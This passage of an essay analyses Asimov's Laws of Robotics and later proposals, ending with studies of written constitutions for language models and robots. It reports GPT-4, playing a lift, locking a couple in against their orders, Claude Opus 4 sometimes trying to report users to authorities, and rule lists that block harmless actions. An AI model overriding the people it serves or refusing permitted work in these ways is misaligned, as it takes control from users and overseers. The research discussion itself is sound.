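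### Clarke's longer list

The Three Laws don't account for everything Asimov's robots do. His robots work without constant instructions, and some supervise other robots. Clarke wrote out the extra laws that the stories seem to assume and added them to Asimov's.

| Law | What it requires | Why Clarke included it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Law | Do not act unless your actions are subject to the laws | Asimov claims that a robot would stop working before its First Law could fail |
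| Law Zero | Do not harm humanity or let it come to harm | Asimov's own addition of 1985 |
| Law One | Do not harm a person or let one come to harm | Asimov's First Law |
| Law Two, first part | Obey people | Asimov's Second Law |
| Law Two, second part | Obey robots placed above you | Some robots oversee others |
| Law Three, first part | Protect a robot placed above you | A robot depends on its overseer |
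| Law Three, second part | Protect yourself | Asimov's Third Law |
| Law Four | Do the work you were programmed for | Owners would tire of giving every instruction |
| Procreation Law | Take no part in making a robot that is not subject to the laws | Robots will design and build other robots |

Each law from One to Four gives way to those above it. Under a strict ranking, adding levels like these reduces deadlocks, because a new level can break a tie but never create one. Without Law Four, a robot that had no orders and saw nobody in danger could choose only by its own safety, but Law Four requires it to work.

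When laws are weighted, adding more of them creates more possible conflicts. Three laws form three pairs that can conflict, and the conflict between the Second and Third Laws made Speedy circle the pool. The seven duties from Law Zero to Law Four form 21 pairs. The designer has to set the strengths of the duties so that none of these pairs balances at the wrong moment.

Even in a strict ranking, each added level is another chance to misplace a rule. Law Four ranks below self-protection, so a robot built to clean out a corrosive tank would refuse until a person ordered it to. Orders from robots rank below orders from people, and Clarke notes that the laws give owners no special status. A visitor to a warehouse could therefore undo a robot overseer's instructions by telling each robot to put its crates back.

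Supervision also brings back the deadlock between orders of equal rank. Clarke thinks no single authority should have the last word, and that a chain of command needs checks and balances, in "a lattice rather than a mere tree structure". In a lattice, a robot can have two equal superiors. If one tells it to open a valve and the other tells it to keep the valve shut, it faces the same kind of conflict as Geronimo, the messenger that seized up between two orders. A tree prevents this by giving each robot only one superior, but it also gives whoever is at the top the unchecked authority Clarke wanted to avoid.

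The first and last laws in the table, the Meta-Law and the Procreation Law, have no exception clauses, so they read as flat prohibitions. Suppose a robot is pulling a swimmer out of a river when it detects a fault in its own First Law circuits. The Meta-Law requires it to stop, and the swimmer drowns. If the Meta-Law ranked lower, a faulty robot could keep acting under a First Law that no longer worked properly. The Procreation Law has to rank above obedience for a similar reason. Otherwise anyone could order a factory robot to build a robot without the Laws, and the factory robot would refuse only if it could foresee someone getting hurt.

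Clarke offered the longer list as evidence that any realistic set of laws would have to be far more complicated than Asimov's, not as a solution. He thought the complication would make the old problems worse and add new ones. He expected that trying to agree on such laws through politics would produce "fuzzy generalities" that no programmer could use.

### Why a strict First Law leaves the others idle

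Clarke's extra levels have no effect if the First Law always decides what the robot does. In *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on machines more intelligent than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that the First Law, made precise, might require a robot to minimise the probability that any human being comes to harm. In that case, he writes, "the other laws become otiose", because the robot could always do something that would change that probability by a microscopic amount.

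Suppose a woman tells her robot to bring her tea. There is a one-in-a-million chance that the robot will trip and scald somebody if it obeys, and no chance that it will if it stands still.

| Option | Change in the chance that somebody gets hurt | Obeys the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the tea | Up by 1 in a million | Yes |
| Stand still | None | No |
| Check the neighbours' smoke alarms | Down by 2 in a million | No |

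If only the first two options existed, a robot that ranked the laws strictly would stand still. It would choose a risk of 0 over a risk of 0.000001 and never consult the Second Law. It would treat every other order the same way, because any movement carries some risk. With the third option available, the inaction clause would make the robot go next door to check the smoke alarms, which is the kind of roaming Moor feared.

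The order would make a difference only if bringing the tea tied exactly for the lowest risk among all the robot's options, which practically never happens when risks are measured this finely. If the woman told the robot to check the smoke alarms, it would, but it was going to do that anyway. Its own survival would matter only because a working robot can protect people, which is how the Nestors reasoned when they stayed in their seats.

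The robots at Hyper Base had already shown this in practice. If the top rule in a strict ranking concerns a quantity that the robot can always improve a little, the rules below it never affect what the robot does.

If the laws are weighted so that disobedience counts as 4, a scald as 100 and a death as 1,000,000, the robot chooses the action with the lowest score. Bringing the tea scores 0.0001, standing still scores 4, and checking the alarms scores 4 − 2 = 2, assuming this reduces a risk of death. The robot therefore brings the tea. If a death counted as 3,000,000, checking the alarms would score 4 − 6 = −2, and the robot would leave to check them.

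Among his many other questions about the First Law, Bostrom asks how physical pain compares with ugly architecture, and whether a sadist is harmed if somebody stops him from tormenting his victim. He quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that everything is vague to a degree people don't realise until they try to make it precise.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), part of a blogger's commentary on Bostrom's book, describes a very powerful robot that puts everybody into a coma so that nobody can get hurt. A designer could add that comas count as harm, but another loophole would then appear. The blog compares this to drafting human laws, whose authors can never foresee every case. The comparison also suggests that human review is a partial answer. Laws are vague but still work tolerably well because a judge can consider an unforeseen case before anything irreversible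 happens. A robot that interprets its own laws and acts on them within a second leaves no time for that review.

### Setting a tolerance

If the robot ignored differences in risk below a cut-off, the Second Law could affect its choice, but the cut-off has to work in a particular way. Suppose the woman wants her tea hot, the robot has three routes through a crowded house, and the designer has told it to ignore differences in risk of up to 2 in a million.

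- The slow route carries no risk, but the tea arrives cold.
- The middle route carries a risk of 1.5 in a million, and the tea arrives lukewarm.
- The fast route carries a risk of 3 in a million, and the tea arrives hot.

If the robot compares the routes two at a time, it prefers the middle one to the slow one, since their risks differ by only 1.5 and lukewarm tea is closer to what she ordered. It prefers the fast route to the middle one for the same reason. But it prefers the slow route to the fast one, because their risks differ by 3, which is over the cut-off. The preferences form a cycle, as they did with the cameras, so the robot never settles on a route.

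The robot can avoid this by comparing every route with the safest one. The slow and middle routes are then within the tolerance and the fast one isn't, so the robot takes the middle route. This method always gives an answer, but it can make the robot accept more risk when its safest option is removed. If a party guest blocks the slow route, the middle route becomes the safest at 1.5, and the fast route is only 1.5 worse, so the robot now takes the fast route.

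A fixed ceiling on risk also avoids that. If the robot may do anything that carries a risk below 2 in a million, it takes the middle route whether or not the guest is in the way. But in an emergency every option may exceed the ceiling, so the robot also needs an instruction to take the least risky one.

None of these versions limits the total risk. If a million robots each carried out a hundred orders a day, and each order had a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone, they would injure about a hundred people every day without any robot exceeding its tolerance. A designer could give each robot a daily allowance of, say, 20 in a million, but the robot would then refuse to make a twenty-first cup of tea even though it is no more dangerous than the first.

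### The First Law as a planning constraint

Twenty years before Bostrom's book, Weld and Etzioni (1994), two computer scientists at the University of Washington, tried a version of the First Law that doesn't minimise anything. In *The First Law of Robotics*, subtitled "a call to arms", they argued that society would reject autonomous machines unless there was a credible way to make them safe. In one of their examples, a construction robot fills a pothole as ordered but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In another, a "softbot", a robot made only of software, is told to bring disk use below 90% and does it by deleting irreplaceable files.

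They considered giving the agent a scale of better and worse outcomes, but decided that the agent might then have to examine every possible plan to find the best one. Instead they wanted an agent that would accept any plan that reached its goal within limits, and they defined two kinds of limit.

The hard kind is called *dont-disturb*. The user names a condition, for example that every file either has a copy on tape or still exists on the disk. If the condition holds for a file when the agent receives its order, it must still hold for that file after every step of the plan. The agent does not have to make the condition true where it was already false. If a user wants all of somebody's files kept private and one is already public, the agent may leave it public.

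Before adding any step to its plan, the agent checks whether the step's effects would break a constraint. If so, it has four ways out:

1. It can show that there is no problem, because the supposed damage was already there at the start.
2. If the step does damage only in certain circumstances, it can make sure that those circumstances don't arise.
3. It can take another action that keeps the condition true. An agent about to delete a paper can copy it to tape first.
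4. It can drop the step and look for another way to reach the goal.

If it finds no other way, it refuses the order. The check takes little computation, since the work for each new step grows only with the number of its effects and the length of the constraint.

The soft kind of limit, *restore*, covers tidiness. The agent may make a mess while it works if it cleans up by the end. If it decompresses a file to print it, it has to compress the file again afterwards. When the only way to carry out an order leaves a mess, the agent still carries it out. Weld and Etzioni therefore split the First Law in two, ranking the avoidance of serious damage above the user's orders and tidiness below them.

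This arrangement avoids Bostrom's trap because a plan either breaks a *dont-disturb* constraint or doesn't, so there is no amount to reduce. The robot uses the user's order to choose among the plans that break none. Bringing the tea breaks nothing on the list, so the robot brings it. The arrangement also avoids the deadlock that a flat prohibition can cause, because doing nothing changes nothing and is therefore always permitted under these constraints. Weld and Etzioni note that any collection of these constraints is consistent, even one that includes a logical contradiction. An agent told not to disturb "P and not P" has to leave P as it is.

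Weld and Etzioni's approach gives up the inaction clause. Like Kallner's modified Nestors, their agent has to avoid causing harm but not to prevent it. However, it doesn't share the Nestors' loophole of the falling weight. Weld and Etzioni assume that each action is indivisible and that only the agent changes the world, so in their model dropping the weight includes its landing on the man, and the constraint forbids it. These assumptions are false in the physical world, where gravity moves the weight after the robot lets go.

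Weld and Etzioni did consider adding the missing half of the law, which covers harm through inaction. The constraints could name whose actions they cover, so that an agent would protect files against "Sam", or against everyone. But they worried that the agent wouldn't know what Sam was trying to do and might tidy up while he was still working, which they guessed users would find "extremely annoying". In a world it knows only partly, the agent might also turn down useful work to spend all its time checking for dangers, like the robot, described two decades later, that leaves to look at the smoke alarms.

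The method also has weaknesses. The agent plans how to reach its goal before it considers tidiness, so it may choose a messy plan when an equally good clean one exists. With many constraints, the planner may have to search much deeper for a safe plan and might never stop, which would look like a deadlock to the user. Most seriously, Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent has complete and correct information and that every action has a certain result. If deleting one file has a one-in-a-million chance of damaging another, the agent must either treat that chance as a violation, which rules out nearly every action, or ignore it, which again means accepting a tolerance. They listed relaxing these assumptions as their most important open problem.

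### Rules for the people who deploy robots

Clarke ended his article with suggestions for the profession that builds robots. He suggested using the content of Asimov's laws as guidelines for designers, settling in advance who is legally responsible for harm, and revising engineers' codes of ethics.

Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University and David Woods of Ohio State University went further and rewrote the laws in *Beyond Asimov* (2009). They objected most to the First Law making the robot responsible for safety. Legally a robot is a product, so when one hurts somebody, people look for whoever set it up wrongly or failed to stop it. Robots in 2009 also couldn't reliably recognise a person, let alone guess what the person intended.

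Murphy and Woods's replacement for the First Law is a rule for people. Nobody may deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. Murphy and Woods thought robotics had a poor safety culture. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon University team set out to drive autonomously from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles without all the necessary permits, and the authorities stopped them in Kansas. Murphy and Woods wanted checklists, emergency plans, and recorders like an aircraft's black box. Many robots at the time lacked a reliable instruction to return home if they lost the radio signal. "Highest standards" is as vague as Asimov's laws, but engineers, regulators and courts have time to work out what it means.

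Murphy and Woods's second law is that "a robot must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles." Asimov's version treats anything a person says to a robot as an order from a superior. Under theirs, a robot might ignore a hacker, and politely ask someone who exceeds his authority to have his superior confirm the request. It might also say "excuse me" when it passes a patient in a hospital corridor, though nobody has ordered it to. Murphy and Woods mention that this law could help with the abuse of robots, and it would have helped Andrew Martin, who had to obey two strangers on a road. Asimov sometimes narrowed his own law in this direction. In a recording that opens HRI Podcast's *The Laws Of Robotics* (2021), he says that a robot must obey orders from "qualified personnel". That restriction would also keep the visitor from rearranging the warehouse, although somebody has to decide who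 is qualified.

Their third law allows a robot enough independence to protect itself, provided that control can pass smoothly between the robot and people. They found it puzzling that a cheap robot vacuum cleaner could detect stairs while expensive bomb-disposal robots left everything to a remote operator, who might be tired and working with a time delay. They compared this to an astronaut on another planet having to ask mission control for permission to duck. A sudden handover in a crisis is also dangerous, so designers have to work out beforehand which situations call for one and who should be in control afterwards. Sometimes that will be the machine, as with aircraft software that doesn't let a pilot override certain commands when there is no time for a person to react.

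Speedy's trouble on Mercury was partly a failure to hand the decision back to a human. A robot built to Murphy and Woods's third law would have gone back when it met the gas and let Donovan decide what to do. Their laws have no counterpart to Asimov's inaction clause, so a robot following them would not drag a technician out of a gamma field and would have no general duty to pull a stranger out of a river.

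### The British principles

A British group reached a similar view a year later. In September 2010, two British research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, brought together people from technology, industry, law, the arts and social science, including Alan Winfield and Tom Sorell. The group's rules went online in 2011, and a journal reprinted them as *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017).

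The group wrote that Asimov's laws are fictional devices that "simply don't work in practice", since a robot cannot know every way a person might come to harm. Their main objection was that the laws try to govern robots as if they were people, when any law should govern the people who design and use robots. They called their own version rules for robotics, "not robots".

| Principle | The group's reason |
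|---|---|
| Do not design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security | The public will not accept robots as safe without it |
| People, not robots, are responsible, and robots should comply with existing law, including privacy | Designers are not lawyers, and a robot that does its job as well as possible may infringe somebody's rights |
| Robots are products and should be safe and secure | Buyers already rely on safety standards for toys and appliances, and robots can be hacked |
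| Do not use the illusion of feelings to exploit vulnerable users | A manufacturer could charge a lonely owner for a robot's supposed needs |
| It should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot | People harmed by a robot need someone from whom to claim compensation |

The third principle replaces Asimov's Third Law with the owner's interest in looking after property. The group considered letting manufacturers build self-defence into robots but deleted the phrase that would have allowed it, because they thought no robot should carry a weapon to protect itself. For the fifth principle, they suggested a register like Britain's car register.

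The principles are numbered but not ranked, so when two of them conflict, or when one conflicts with a robot's usefulness, the designer has to find a balance. The group's example is a robot that watches a vulnerable person around the clock and sends the data to a hospital. The benefit to the person's health has to be weighed against their privacy and right to refuse treatment. The Andersons' medical program had to settle much the same conflict, and the principles leave it to people to decide case by case.

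Gning, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of the EPSRC Principles of Robotics in regard to key research topics*, argued that the five rules overlap and may not be sufficient. An American industry group, Silicon Valley Robotics, still adapted them into its own "5 Laws of Robotics", which are listed in Robohub's *What is good robot design*. The American version says that robots should not be designed as weapons, but omits the British rules' exception for national security.

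Rules for people don't remove the need for rules inside the machine. Under the fifth principle, the family of someone who fell into the hole in Winfield's arena could find out who was responsible for robot A. But A would still have half a second to choose between H and H2, and its designers would have to write the rules for that choice.

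## The Three Laws as written instructions for language models

The designers of Winfield's robot A had to write its rules as code and numbers. In 2009, roboticists gave this reason for not doing the same with Asimov's laws: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) quotes the remark to show how much has changed. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, can read a rule in English and judge whether an action breaks it. Engineers now let such models choose what some robots do, so they can give a robot the Three Laws by pasting them above its other instructions.

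Google DeepMind's AutoRT did something close to this in 2024. A language model proposed tasks for a group of robots and checked them against a "constitution" of rules that the researchers had written by hand. The first few rules came from Asimov, but the First Law had no inaction clause, and protecting the robot ranked above obeying people. This combines General Kallner's First Law with the second of Munroe's six orders, the "frustrating world". That order probably suits research robots in an office, where anybody might ask one to lift something too heavy, because refusing a request is better than breaking the robot's arm.

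Researchers can also swap the laws for other text and measure the difference, which nobody could do with a positronic brain.

### Writing the test questions

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind created the ASIMOV Benchmark to test everyday knowledge about safety, such as that a soft toy doesn't belong on a hot stove. They built its questions from three kinds of material.

The first source was photographs taken by robots and by people wearing head cameras. A model suggested a change that would make each scene dangerous, such as adding a chainsaw, and an image generator redrew the picture. The model then wrote several situations for each picture, with good and bad instructions for each situation. For example, telling a robot to cut a table leg with the chainsaw is fine if its job is to demolish furniture, but not if it is a butler clearing the table.

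The second was a database of injuries treated in American emergency departments. Starting from 338,265 cases in 2023, the model wrote short scenes in the voice of the injured person. In one, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline and the instruction is to forget the guard.

The third was a set of dilemmas, many of them from *SciFi-Benchmark*, a companion paper with the same lead researcher. A model recalled 824 films, novels, series and scientific books, found moments in them when a machine made a decision, and turned each moment into a question with good and bad answers. This produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 answers.

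People labelled only a small part of the material. For the science fiction test, three raters judged 264 answers to 51 questions from six works, including "Runaround". The main scores use the 189 answers on which all three agreed. A model's score is the share of its verdicts that match theirs, so guessing would score about 50%.

### What the laws added

The researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, one constitution after another and asked whether each action violated it. When there was no constitution, they asked whether the action was undesirable. They repeated the tests after telling the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still follow its constitution.

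| Constitution | ASIMOV Benchmark, normal | ASIMOV Benchmark, swapped | Science fiction test, normal | Science fiction test, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Three Laws and Zeroth Law | 85.0% | 57.3% | 91.0% | 72.5% |
| Best list of 128 generated rules | 87.7% | 80.9% | 91.5% | 92.3% |

The last row uses a different list for each test, the one with the best average. Each list is about 300,000 characters long, compared with 370 for the Three Laws.

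On the science fiction test, the model got 172 of the 189 answers right (91.0%) when given the Three Laws. It got the same score with the version that includes the Zeroth Law, and with a single sentence telling it to do what is best for humanity. With the list of 128 rules, it got 173. These texts have little in common, so the model probably knew most of the answers already. With no constitution it got 150, but some of the 22 extra answers may come from a change in the question, since *SciFi-Benchmark* acknowledges that asking whether an answer breaks a rule is easier than asking whether it is undesirable.

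The Three Laws matter more when the model's own judgment is unreliable. In the swapped condition, they nearly doubled its score on the ASIMOV Benchmark. Adding the Zeroth Law then lowered the score by almost eight points on that benchmark but raised it by three answers on the science fiction test, so these results don't show whether it helps.

Both papers suggest that specific rules hold up better under the swap. Their example is a rule against leaving a fenced area, which a model can apply without knowing what is good. A model needs that knowledge to apply a rule against harming humanity, and partly needs it to apply the First Law.

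On the injury questions alone, the laws lowered Gemini's score from 89.7% to 87.6% and raised that of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from 90.6% to 92.0%. People had labelled only 163 of these answers, so Gemini's drop amounts to three or four answers. Six rules generated from the photographs scored higher than the laws with both models, at 94.7% and 93.2%.

The laws might do badly on injuries because they bind only robots, and many of the scenes involve a person about to do something careless. A literal reader would answer that a man who forgets the guard on his mandoline has broken no law, and the scoring would count that answer as a mistake.

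A smaller test in the same paper also suggests that the laws can hinder a model. A second copy of Gemini checked seven dangerous commands that a manipulated driving system had already issued, such as one to ignore a stop sign. It caught five when given the Three Laws and the Zeroth Law, and all seven with the same prompting but no constitution. Sermanet and colleagues don't attribute the two misses to any particular law, but the ranking of the laws could cause some misses. An order to drive an empty car into a barrier endangers only the car, so the Second Law's demand for obedience outranks the Third Law. The two men on the road relied on the same ranking when they gave orders to Andrew Martin.

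### Amending the First Law

A robot surgeon that took the First Law literally would refuse to operate, Sermanet and colleagues point out, because surgery injures the patient. The inaction clause would forbid it to refuse. This is the deadlock of the prohibition reading, and the researchers used a language model to find and repair such cases automatically:

1. The model invents a situation in which following the rule gives a bad result.
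2. It amends the rule to cover that situation.
3. It repeats both steps until it finds no more problems, or until it has done a set number of rounds.

For the First Law, the model added that a robot should "minimize harm". Asimov's advanced robots had made the same change.

After one round of amendments, the Three Laws got 181 of the 189 science fiction answers right, the best normal score of any constitution in the test. But in the swapped condition, their score fell from 70.9% before the amendments to 45.0% after, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because a robot told to minimise harm has to judge which harm is greater, and the swap had reversed the model's judgments. The original law is cruder but depends less on the judgment of whoever applies it.

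The effect varies by list. Five rounds of amendments raised the score of one list of 32 generated rules from 68.7% to 80.6%, averaged over the normal and swapped conditions. They also made the list more than eleven times as long, and longer lists generally did better in the swapped condition.

Amendment can also bring back something Asimov wrote. One rule that the model drew from the play *R.U.R.* forbade a robot to start violence against people "unless in immediate self-defense". A robot could use this exception to justify hurting somebody, so the model amended the rule to forbid self-defence that poses any risk to a person, which is in effect the exception clause of the Third Law.

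Other generated rules show why somebody has to read the list before using it. In a live demonstration over a video call, Gemini correctly objected to cutting a hand with a knife, citing a rule against harming living things, but then objected to cutting a banana because another rule protected fragile items. A third rule forbade touching door handles without adult supervision. Sermanet and colleagues wrote that the door-handle rule might be sensible in a hospital and absurd elsewhere, and that no single constitution would suit every place.

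### Two questions about Speedy

*SciFi-Benchmark* examines the 12 mistakes that Gemini made with one of the best lists, which had 128 rules after five rounds of amendments. Three of the mistakes came from two questions based on "Runaround".

In the first question, the robot is circling near an element that its crew needs to survive. The raters all agreed that it shouldn't just keep circling and that it could send a distress signal. They disagreed about whether it should retreat for good and about whether it should press on, so the researchers left both answers out of the score. These are the answers that settle the conflict between the laws.

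In the second question, the robot refuses to return to the selenium pool despite its orders. The model that wrote the question from memory had swapped two of the laws, making self-preservation the Second and obedience the Third. A robot that strictly followed that order would be right to refuse, but the raters still approved of going back. Gemini acknowledged that going back obeyed the rule about orders, but marked it as a violation because other rules on the list seemed to protect the robot.

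According to the paper, the model didn't rank the rules sensibly and let any violation block an action, which may be a weakness of constitutions that don't state their priorities. This is again the prohibition reading, and it blocks more harmless actions as the list grows. If each of 128 rules had an independent 1% chance of forbidding a harmless action, only about 28% of harmless actions would be allowed. Gemini can't usually have read the list this literally, since it judged 177 of the 189 answers correctly.

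The form of the test also encourages this reading. A ranking helps a robot choose between two options, but the researchers asked about one option at a time, for a yes or no answer. If nobody mentions the tractor, Robbie violates the First Law when he knocks the breath out of Gloria. A model can work out the alternatives from the description, but the question doesn't require it to.

The scores also measure only whether a model recognises a good answer. *SciFi-Benchmark* lists further limits, including that the model may have memorised the stories and that three raters are a very small sample of human opinion.

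### The lift

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation in which the laws led GPT-4 to a more surprising decision. The researchers told the model that it was a robot operating a lift and had to follow the Three Laws. A previous passenger had said that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus and that the government had ordered everybody to stay indoors, where they were. A couple who seemed unaware of this got in and insisted on going to the lobby.

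GPT-4 shut the doors and locked the couple in to keep them safe. When the researchers later told it that some time had passed, it let them out, on the grounds that keeping them longer risked doing more harm than good.

The lift must have refused mainly because of the inaction clause. The couple's demand was an order, so the Second Law required the lift to take them down unless this conflicted with the First. Taking somebody to a lobby doesn't injure them, so only the clause about allowing people to come to harm gave the lift a reason to refuse. With General Kallner's shortened First Law, it would have gone to the lobby.

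The first half of the First Law was a reason to open the doors, if being locked in a lift counts as an injury. GPT-4 at first gave this little or no weight, then gave it more as time passed. If the risk from the virus counted as 6 units of harm and each hour in the lift as 1, a robot that minimised harm would open the doors after six hours. He and colleagues describe GPT-4's decision as a utilitarian assessment that traded one obligation against another. But the law gives no units for measuring harm, so GPT-4 had to supply the trade-off itself.

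It also had to settle several other points on which the laws give no guidance:

- It had heard about the lockdown only from a passenger, and the laws don't specify how sure a robot has to be.
- The government's order was an order from people too, and the Second Law doesn't say whether it outranks the couple's.
- A lobby is indoors. For two people who have already stepped into a lift, "where they are" could mean the lift, the floor or the whole building.

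The obvious choice was to tell the couple about the virus and let them decide, but nothing in the laws required the robot to start with a warning. Tom Sorell would similarly let an elderly person decide whether to take a steep walk, though his rule doesn't quite fit here, since it covers only minor injuries and an infected person can infect others.

A narrower definition of harm might have made things worse. He and his colleagues point out that a model told to minimise harm could count only physical harm or could include emotional harm as well. A robot that counts only physical harm would consider the virus but not the distress of being locked in, so it would never have a reason to open the doors.

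A single conversation can't show how often a model would do this, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. The example does show that the same text can support both locking the doors and opening them.

### Five judges and 56 rules

He and colleagues wanted to measure how much the meaning of a rule depends on who applies it. They focused mainly on constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced for training its models. A model writes an answer, a copy criticises it using a principle drawn at random each time from the constitution, and the model revises the answer. Training on the results then shifts the model's behaviour.

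This procedure doesn't rank the principles, so when one favours a helpful answer and another a cautious one, some draws push the model toward helpfulness and others toward caution. The outcome is probably closer to weighting than to either of the other readings, with weights that depend on how often each principle is drawn.

Anthropic also took part in an experiment in which about 1,000 American adults proposed and voted on principles. One proposal was "The AI must protect its existence at all costs", which is Asimov's Third Law without its exceptions. He et al. cite it as an example of the unserious or harmful suggestions that passed the initial screening.

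For their own experiment, the researchers adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude. They took real conversations between people and a chatbot and asked five freely available models whether the chatbot's answer complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations.

They measured disagreement by entropy. If a share *p* of the judges finds that an answer complies and the rest find that it doesn't, the entropy in bits is

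−p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

It is 0 when all five agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

One of the two worst rules required an answer to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and the judges disagreed about it in more than 85% of conversations. Asimov's robot Daneel had the same trouble with the Zeroth Law, despite having thousands of years to consider it.

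The five models also tended to read rules broadly. He and colleagues told each model to interpret a rule narrowly, by its text, and then broadly, by its purpose. Where the two instructions led to opposite verdicts, they checked which verdict the model gave without either instruction. It was usually the broad one, and almost always so for a rule about minimising existential risks to humanity. A model that reads such a rule broadly could take it as permission to interfere, and the researchers worry about a similar principle in Anthropic's early constitution, which favours answers "less risky for humanity in the long run". They mention Anthropic's report that its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities for serious wrongdoing, though they admit that a causal link is hard to establish.

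### Remedies from the courts

To deal with vague rules, He and colleagues borrowed two remedies from the courts. The first is to tell judges how to interpret the rules. The researchers wrote 12 instructions based on the principles that American judges use to read statutes, and gave them to the five models one at a time. They tested the instructions on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations. With no instruction, the models disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on every rule. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

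Narrowing the range of permitted interpretations can increase entropy, although the paper argues that it can only reduce entropy or leave it unchanged. Suppose an answer complies under three of four permitted interpretations, so the entropy is 0.81. If the designers then forbid two of those three, the remaining two interpretations split evenly and the entropy rises to 1. Entropy is sure to fall to zero only if the designers permit a single interpretation and every judge applies it in the same way. The researchers do report that some of their instructions failed to help.

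The second remedy is to rewrite the rule, as a government agency does when it turns a vague statute into detailed regulations. One model judges a case under each of the 12 instructions, and another rewrites the rule to make the verdicts agree. In the formal version, the aim is to find the set of rules *C* with the lowest value of

(the most disagreement that C causes in any scenario) + λ × Ω(C)

Ω(C) is a penalty for undesirable features, such as length or distance from the original wording, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

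Without the penalty, the best rewrite of the First Law might be one that forbids nothing, because a rule that every answer satisfies would cause no disagreement. But if λ is too large, the rule hardly changes.

He et al. report that both remedies made verdicts significantly more consistent. Consistency is useful because a couple in a lift ought to be able to predict whether the doors will open. But it doesn't guarantee a good verdict, since five judges who all read the inaction clause broadly would all keep the doors shut.

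The researchers also describe a legal principle that could help with deadlock, although they suggest it only for spotting contradictory proposals. When two provisions adopted at the same time truly contradict each other, a court gives effect to neither. Applied to the Second Law, this principle would cancel two equally strong, conflicting orders, and the robot would fall back on its other duties. A messenger like Geronimo could then go on its way instead of freezing. But applied to the First Law, it would cancel both duties of a robot that can save only one of two drowning people, and both would drown.

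### Priorities that run in a circle

Legal systems also rank their rules. He and colleagues give the example of the American Constitution, under which federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Ranking rules works only if the priorities fit into a single order, and judgments about particular cases may not fit into one.

Take the robot lift again, and three situations in which most people would probably agree on what it should do:

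1. A passenger orders it down to a basement that is on fire. Preventing harm comes before obedience.
2. A passenger orders one more trip, which will wear out the motor slightly. Obedience comes before self-protection.
3. A passenger is about to bruise an elbow, and the lift can prevent this only by destroying its motor. Self-protection comes before preventing harm.

No ranking of the three duties can give all three answers, because avoiding harm would have to rank above obedience, obedience above self-protection, and self-protection above avoiding harm. Each of Munroe's six orderings gives at most two of the three answers.

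| Order, from the top | Munroe's label | Situations it gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Don't harm, obey, protect yourself | Balanced world | 1 and 2 |
| Don't harm, protect yourself, obey | Frustrating world | 1 |
| Obey, don't harm, protect yourself | Killbot hellscape | 2 |
| Obey, protect yourself, don't harm | Killbot hellscape | 2 and 3 |
| Protect yourself, don't harm, obey | Terrifying standoff | 1 and 3 |
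| Protect yourself, obey, don't harm | Killbot hellscape | 3 |

By this count, Asimov's order does no better than one of the hellscape orders. The count is flawed because it treats a wrecked motor and a passenger in a burning basement as equally bad mistakes. The percentages in the two Google DeepMind papers have the same weakness, because they weight every wrong answer equally.

Fixed weights can give all three answers. If harm has a weight of 10, disobedience 4 and damage 1, then in the fire a harm of 5 scores 50, against 4 for refusing the order. On the extra trip, refusing scores 4, against 2 for wear on the motor. For the elbow, a harm of 0.1 scores 1, against 100 for damage to the motor. The duties formed a circle only when they were ranked by name, without the amounts at stake, which differed in each case.

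A longer list can also work if the lift's designers split the First Law as Weld and Etzioni did, ranking avoiding serious harm first, then obedience, then self-protection, then avoiding trivial harm. Someone has to decide which harms are trivial, and a new situation may require another split.

Neither weighting the duties nor splitting them works if the judgments are still circular when the amounts at stake stay the same. Suppose that a model puts honesty above kindness, kindness above privacy and privacy above honesty, with the same amount at stake under each. No weights can reproduce this, because honesty would have to score higher than itself. Splitting the duties by amount doesn't help either, because the amounts don't differ.

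A designer could miss such a circle. *SciFi-Benchmark* assembled its longer constitutions by having a model compare rules two at a time and put them in order of importance. A program that sorts a list this way doesn't compare every pair. If the model puts honesty above kindness and kindness above privacy, the program places honesty first and privacy last without comparing those two. If it had started with kindness and privacy and then compared honesty with privacy, it could have placed honesty last.

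A list of 128 rules has 8,128 pairs, and an ordinary sorting program needs fewer than 900 comparisons to rank the rules. A language model could compare the other 7,000 or so pairs in very little time, but if its answers formed a circle, with rule A above B, B above C, and C above A, somebody would still have to decide which answer to overrule.
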